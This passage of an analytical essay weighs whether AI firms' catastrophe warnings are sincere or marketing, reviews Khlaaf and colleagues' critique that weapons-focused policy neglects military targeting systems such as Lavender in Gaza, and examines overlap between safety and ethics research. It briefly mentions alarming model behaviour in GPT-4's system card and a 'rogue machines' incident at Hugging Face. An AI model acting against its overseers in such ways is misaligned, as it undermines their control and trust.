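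Other writers suggest that AI companies benefit from describing their products as dangerous. System cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's tests and failures, are voluntary, although they look like mandatory safety disclosures (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI told an alarming story about the model without mentioning the people who had prompted and helped it. The magazine suggests that such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy". An essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that calling their own products dangerous helps executives avoid regulation and gain more control over the technology.

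Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry. In 1953 cigarette executives met at a New York hotel and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies take a radically different approach by flooding the public with potential future risks. Swoboda and colleagues use the same history to dispute the charge that existential risk is an industry strategy, since industries that fear regulation have usually played down the dangers of their products. The comparison with tobacco therefore does little to resolve the disagreement.

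A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it, as with makers of smoke alarms. Price thinks decision-makers should ignore attacks on a messenger's motives unless those motives affect the message's credibility. A company's financial interest does affect credibility, so decision-makers should look for evidence from outside the company. The British institute's tests and Epoch AI's review showed that Mythos Preview's jump in ability was real. They also partly supported Khlaaf, because the model's advantage was much less clear at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

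The warnings of September 2026 are harder to explain as marketing. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", according to *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026). He had left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The episode might complicate the company's plans to sell shares to the public, according to The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*.

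Anthropic itself planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence of sincerity. Coxon's lost shares are better evidence, but only of Coxon's own sincerity. An employee can be sincere while the employer benefits from people believing its products are immensely powerful.

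The public had trouble telling these possibilities apart. Axios notes that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI, critics hear either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. It adds that the companies work with models weeks before anyone else, so they may be warning about progress that outsiders cannot yet see. In the article on Portside, Jetelina wondered whether the September warnings were hype before a share sale or a distraction from the industry's wealth and use of natural resources. She guessed the truth was somewhere in the middle.

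The warnings also did not keep politicians away. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Companies may still hope to influence the rules that follow, and Anthropic's draft bill gives critics some reason to suspect this. But these warnings were mainly about superintelligence, so they are only indirect evidence about why companies talk about weapons. Even if the marketing charge is true and companies gain from such talk, that doesn't prove that people harmed by AI lose from it.

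### Military surveillance and targeting

The fullest version of the complaint about security framing was published in 2024, before most of the evidence on biological and cyber uplift existed. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that policymakers focus so much on whether AI might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that they neglect uses that already put civilians' lives at stake, such as military surveillance and target selection.

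Khlaaf and colleagues begin their argument with personal data. Companies train general-purpose models on huge amounts of text and images, including information about ordinary people. An army or a spy agency can use the same information to work out who someone is, where they go and whom they know. Adversaries can do this too, since anyone can buy access to a commercial model and researchers have shown ways to extract training data from one. Khlaaf and colleagues know of no reliable way to prevent this, and conclude that commercial models could connect the data people leave behind online to automated lists of targets.

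Khlaaf and colleagues then argue that rules designed with weapons of mass destruction in mind miss this danger. In 2023 the Biden administration required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Almost no model met that threshold at the time, so the rule did not cover the models that armed forces were adopting. A system for choosing targets can also be quite small. They would prefer to keep personal data out of the training of commercial models, require developers to trace the data and labour that go into military systems, and perhaps separate military AI from commercial models altogether.

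Their main example is Israel's use of three systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, in Gaza. In 2024 +972 Magazine reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three is a general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots. They treat the systems as a precedent for what armies might do with such models, and cite companies already advertising such models to the Pentagon for writing targeting reports.

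This example makes it harder to say that catastrophic misuse has not happened yet. If a state used AI to kill thousands of people wrongfully, that would be catastrophic misuse, whether or not anyone called it a security threat. Deciding whether Gaza is such a case would require knowing how many deaths the systems added to those the army would have caused anyway, and whether the army intended wrongful harm. A death caused by a mistaken match is closer to an accident, but less so if commanders know the error rate and accept it.

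Khlaaf and colleagues are less convincing about what caused the neglect. The European Commission excluded purely military systems from its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release and the alarm about chatbots and bioweapons. Governments rarely want civilian regulators to supervise their armies, so they would probably have exempted themselves anyway, and the fear of terrorists with chatbots may only have made the exemption less noticeable. Khlaaf and colleagues' description of weapons risks as "hypothetical" is also dated, now that Anthropic treats its best models as able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon.

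Their criticism of who counts as a threat is stronger. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exempt lawful activity of the federal government, and Britain's AI Security Institute stopped working on bias but still works on crime. Anthropic's September 2026 report does describe surveillance by states, including Mali. But the report covers users the company wanted to stop, so it is unlikely to include the US government's lawful contracts.

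Other evidence has had to come from outside the companies. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, published "Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain", which criticises armed forces for relying on error-prone AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. In September The Intercept used contracts to report on how closely AI companies work with the Pentagon. But Anthropic and the Pentagon have also been in dispute over the company's safeguards on military use.

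Testing AI models for uses in political repression need not reduce attention to terrorism. An agency that tests whether a model could help plan a biological attack could also test whether it could compile a list of dissidents from public data. The obstacle is that the government funding the second test might want to use the model for that purpose.

### Whether the camps have drawn closer

Roytburg and Miller report that 83% of collaborations stay within one field, but their more detailed results show a less extreme division between the two research communities. Among safety specialists, 73.5% of collaborations were with other safety specialists, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. These two figures produce an overall 83% only if one leaves out every collaboration with an author who publishes on both subjects, and such authors make up half of everyone with at least two papers.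 The 83% is therefore evidence that specialists seldom work with specialists from the other field, but not much evidence about the many people who publish in both.

The remaining links depend heavily on a small group of researchers. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, about 9% of the total, the share of collaborations that crossed fields fell from 17% to 9%. Their analysis also pools papers from 2020 to 2025, so it can't show whether the fields were moving together or apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that most papers ignore the other field doesn't show this either.

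Besides the dispute over resources, Roytburg and Miller describe engineers' complaint that a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" is often too general to build into a model. Work on misuse could help, because a request such as "don't let this model identify strangers from photographs" is specific enough to test, and meeting it would also protect people whom ethics researchers care about.

Campaigners have their own reason to bring the subjects together. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) looks for ways to build a public movement around AI risk and finds little strong evidence that years of publicity about extinction have increased public interest. It therefore recommends talking about more concrete harms. Coxon's post, with 150 million views, shows that a warning of extinction can attract wide attention, but it may not lead readers to join a movement months later.

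The two sides also seem to agree that outsiders should check the companies' work. Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute told Politico in September that industry self-regulation would never be reliable enough. Khlaaf said companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and Amodei, whose company she has criticised all year, also wants outside evaluators. Khlaaf and Amodei still disagree about what those evaluators would find. She thought the story of rogue machines at Hugging Face distracted from a badly specified task and an insecure test environment, while he saw the same incident as a reason to slow down the whole industry.
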